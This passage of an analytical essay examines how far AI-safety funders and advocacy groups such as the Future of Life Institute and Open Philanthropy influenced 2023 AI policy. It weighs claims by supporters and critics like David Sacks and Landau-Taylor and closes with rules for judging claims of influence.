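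The narrower claim, that the letter made such fears respectable, has support from outside the institute. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had helped to "normalize expressing deep AI fears". Dragoș Tudorache, who credited the letter with waking Britain up, had no obvious reason to flatter the institute. Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute a year after the letter in *The Pause Letter*, is probably also right that it set off a global debate about a temporary halt.

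The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) says its policy team "shaped crucial AI governance frameworks" in Europe and the United States. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. The institute campaigned for such rules, but the known evidence does not indicate that it helped draft the executive order, the company commitments or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

### Sacks's "doomer industrial complex"

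In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he alleged a $1 billion plot by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His charge was about why Americans dislike AI, not who wrote the 2023 proposals.

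His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries also differ in their news media, politics and recent economic history, and the poll cannot separate these possible causes.

Sacks also relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk from AI. She found that a few donors had given them more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest, and concluded that the movement was top-down. Her total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, so it does not measure spending on propaganda or lobbying.

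An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' money did not lead most people to fear what the donors had in mind. But he gave no figures, and people can worry about both their jobs and extinction.

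Sacks had a stake in the argument as a venture capitalist and as an opponent of AI regulation. If voters distrust AI only because someone paid to frighten them, politicians have less reason to act on that distrust.

Landau-Taylor (2025) gives a more detailed hostile account in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He writes that activists were "staffing key positions in the U.S. and British governments", and he traces their careers and grants. He also points out that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was briefly a trustee of Anthropic's governing trust in 2023. Matheny stepped down within months to avoid a possible conflict with RAND's policy work.

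Landau-Taylor also argued that these activists had inspired the founding of OpenAI and so sped up the technology they feared. He said he had predicted something similar in 2013, so his account of a powerful but self-defeating movement would, if true, also vindicate his own prediction. He called the Future of Life Institute "Open Philanthropy-funded", which was true for a time. Open Philanthropy's own list shows grants to the institute every year from 2015 to 2018 but none in 2019 or 2020, so the list is not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 letter.

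Other critics say the companies played the leading role. Jack Stilgoe said Britain had let the industry set the agenda, and Felipe Thomaz attributed the summit's agreement on testing to lobbying by the largest firms. Stilgoe was not a neutral observer either, because his field, "responsible AI", competes with work on extreme risks for officials' attention.

The two kinds of critic disagree about the network's purpose. Tim Stretton, the watchdog quoted in Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellows, thought Open Philanthropy's money helped the AI industry put its own people into Congress. Sacks thought it was turning the public against AI. The foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic partly support Stretton's view, and its grants to groups that want stricter rules partly support Sacks's. Neither view explains who wrote a particular proposal.

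### Why agreement between friends and critics proves little

When a foundation and its opponents both say that it changed government policy, their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because each side has a motive for saying so. Donors like to hear that a small gift had a large effect. Opponents want a single hidden author to expose, since blaming a licence, a reporting rule and a testing body on one billionaire means they don't have to argue against each of them.

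Claims of credit or blame are weak evidence of influence. Suppose a foundation would claim influence 90% of the time if it had some, and 75% of the time if it had none. Its claim multiplies the odds that it was influential by only 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. If an equally unreliable critic independently makes the same claim, the combined factor is 1.44. If the critic relied on the foundation's annual report, the factor stays at 1.2.

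Critics seem to get much of their evidence from the network itself. For example, Landau-Taylor reported that Matheny could spend a grant to RAND at his own discretion, a fact the foundation had already made public.

Officials and think tanks tend to understate influence rather than exaggerate it. A senator doesn't want to look like someone else's mouthpiece, and a think tank depends on its reputation for independence. American charities face legal limits on lobbying. Funders can understate their part too. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the foundation's public database generally left out grants it had advised other donors to make, partly to avoid taking undue credit. Anyone who relies on the database will therefore underestimate the foundation's reach.

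### Four claims checked against the record

Two of these claims come from supporters of the agenda and two from critics.

| Claim | Evidence from dated records | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, on 2023: its work covered checks on computing customers, "measures now being explored by the US government" | The order that GovAI links to dates from January 2021 | True, but the government had the idea before GovAI's paper |
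| Coefficient Giving, 2026: from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety | FHI hired two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 | The foundation enlarged a field that others had started |
| Sacks, 2025: Bankman-Fried helped to pay for the network | FTX and his Future Fund collapsed in late 2022 | True of earlier grants, but he was not a source of new money in 2023 |
| Landau-Taylor, 2025: GiveWell and Open Philanthropy directed "approximately all funding" for effective altruist organisations | GovAI, then part of the charity Effective Ventures, had several other large donors in 2023 | They directed much of the funding |

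All four accounts start from something true. GovAI's sentence is accurate as written, and only a reader who doesn't follow the link is likely to mistake it for a claim of influence. Landau-Taylor calls Bankman-Fried the second-largest effective altruist donor elsewhere in the article, which undermines his own figure.

### Rules for reading such accounts

1. Prefer records from before the outcome, because they include the failures. When Muehlhauser published his twelve policy ideas in April 2023, an Open Philanthropy newsletter called them "tentative". They included two licences that Congress never adopted, and a list of the foundation's successes would leave those out.
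2. Ask what an admission cost the person who made it. In 2025 Berger wondered whether "avoidable oversteps" by safety advocates had contributed to a backlash against regulation. This was awkward for him, since he had funded many of them, so it deserves some weight. But it also assumes that the advocates mattered enough to provoke a backlash.
3. Look for a specific sentence, official and date. "Shaped" and "contributed to" could describe someone who wrote a clause or someone who attended one meeting. *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of 2023 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, is even vaguer, with lawmakers taking "dramatic regulatory steps" amid "the doomsaying".
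4. Compare what an organisation told different audiences. Matheny made more of RAND's part in the executive order to his own staff than a spokesperson did to the press, but both accounts imply that RAND's advice reached the officials preparing it. That common ground is more reliable than the emphasis in either.
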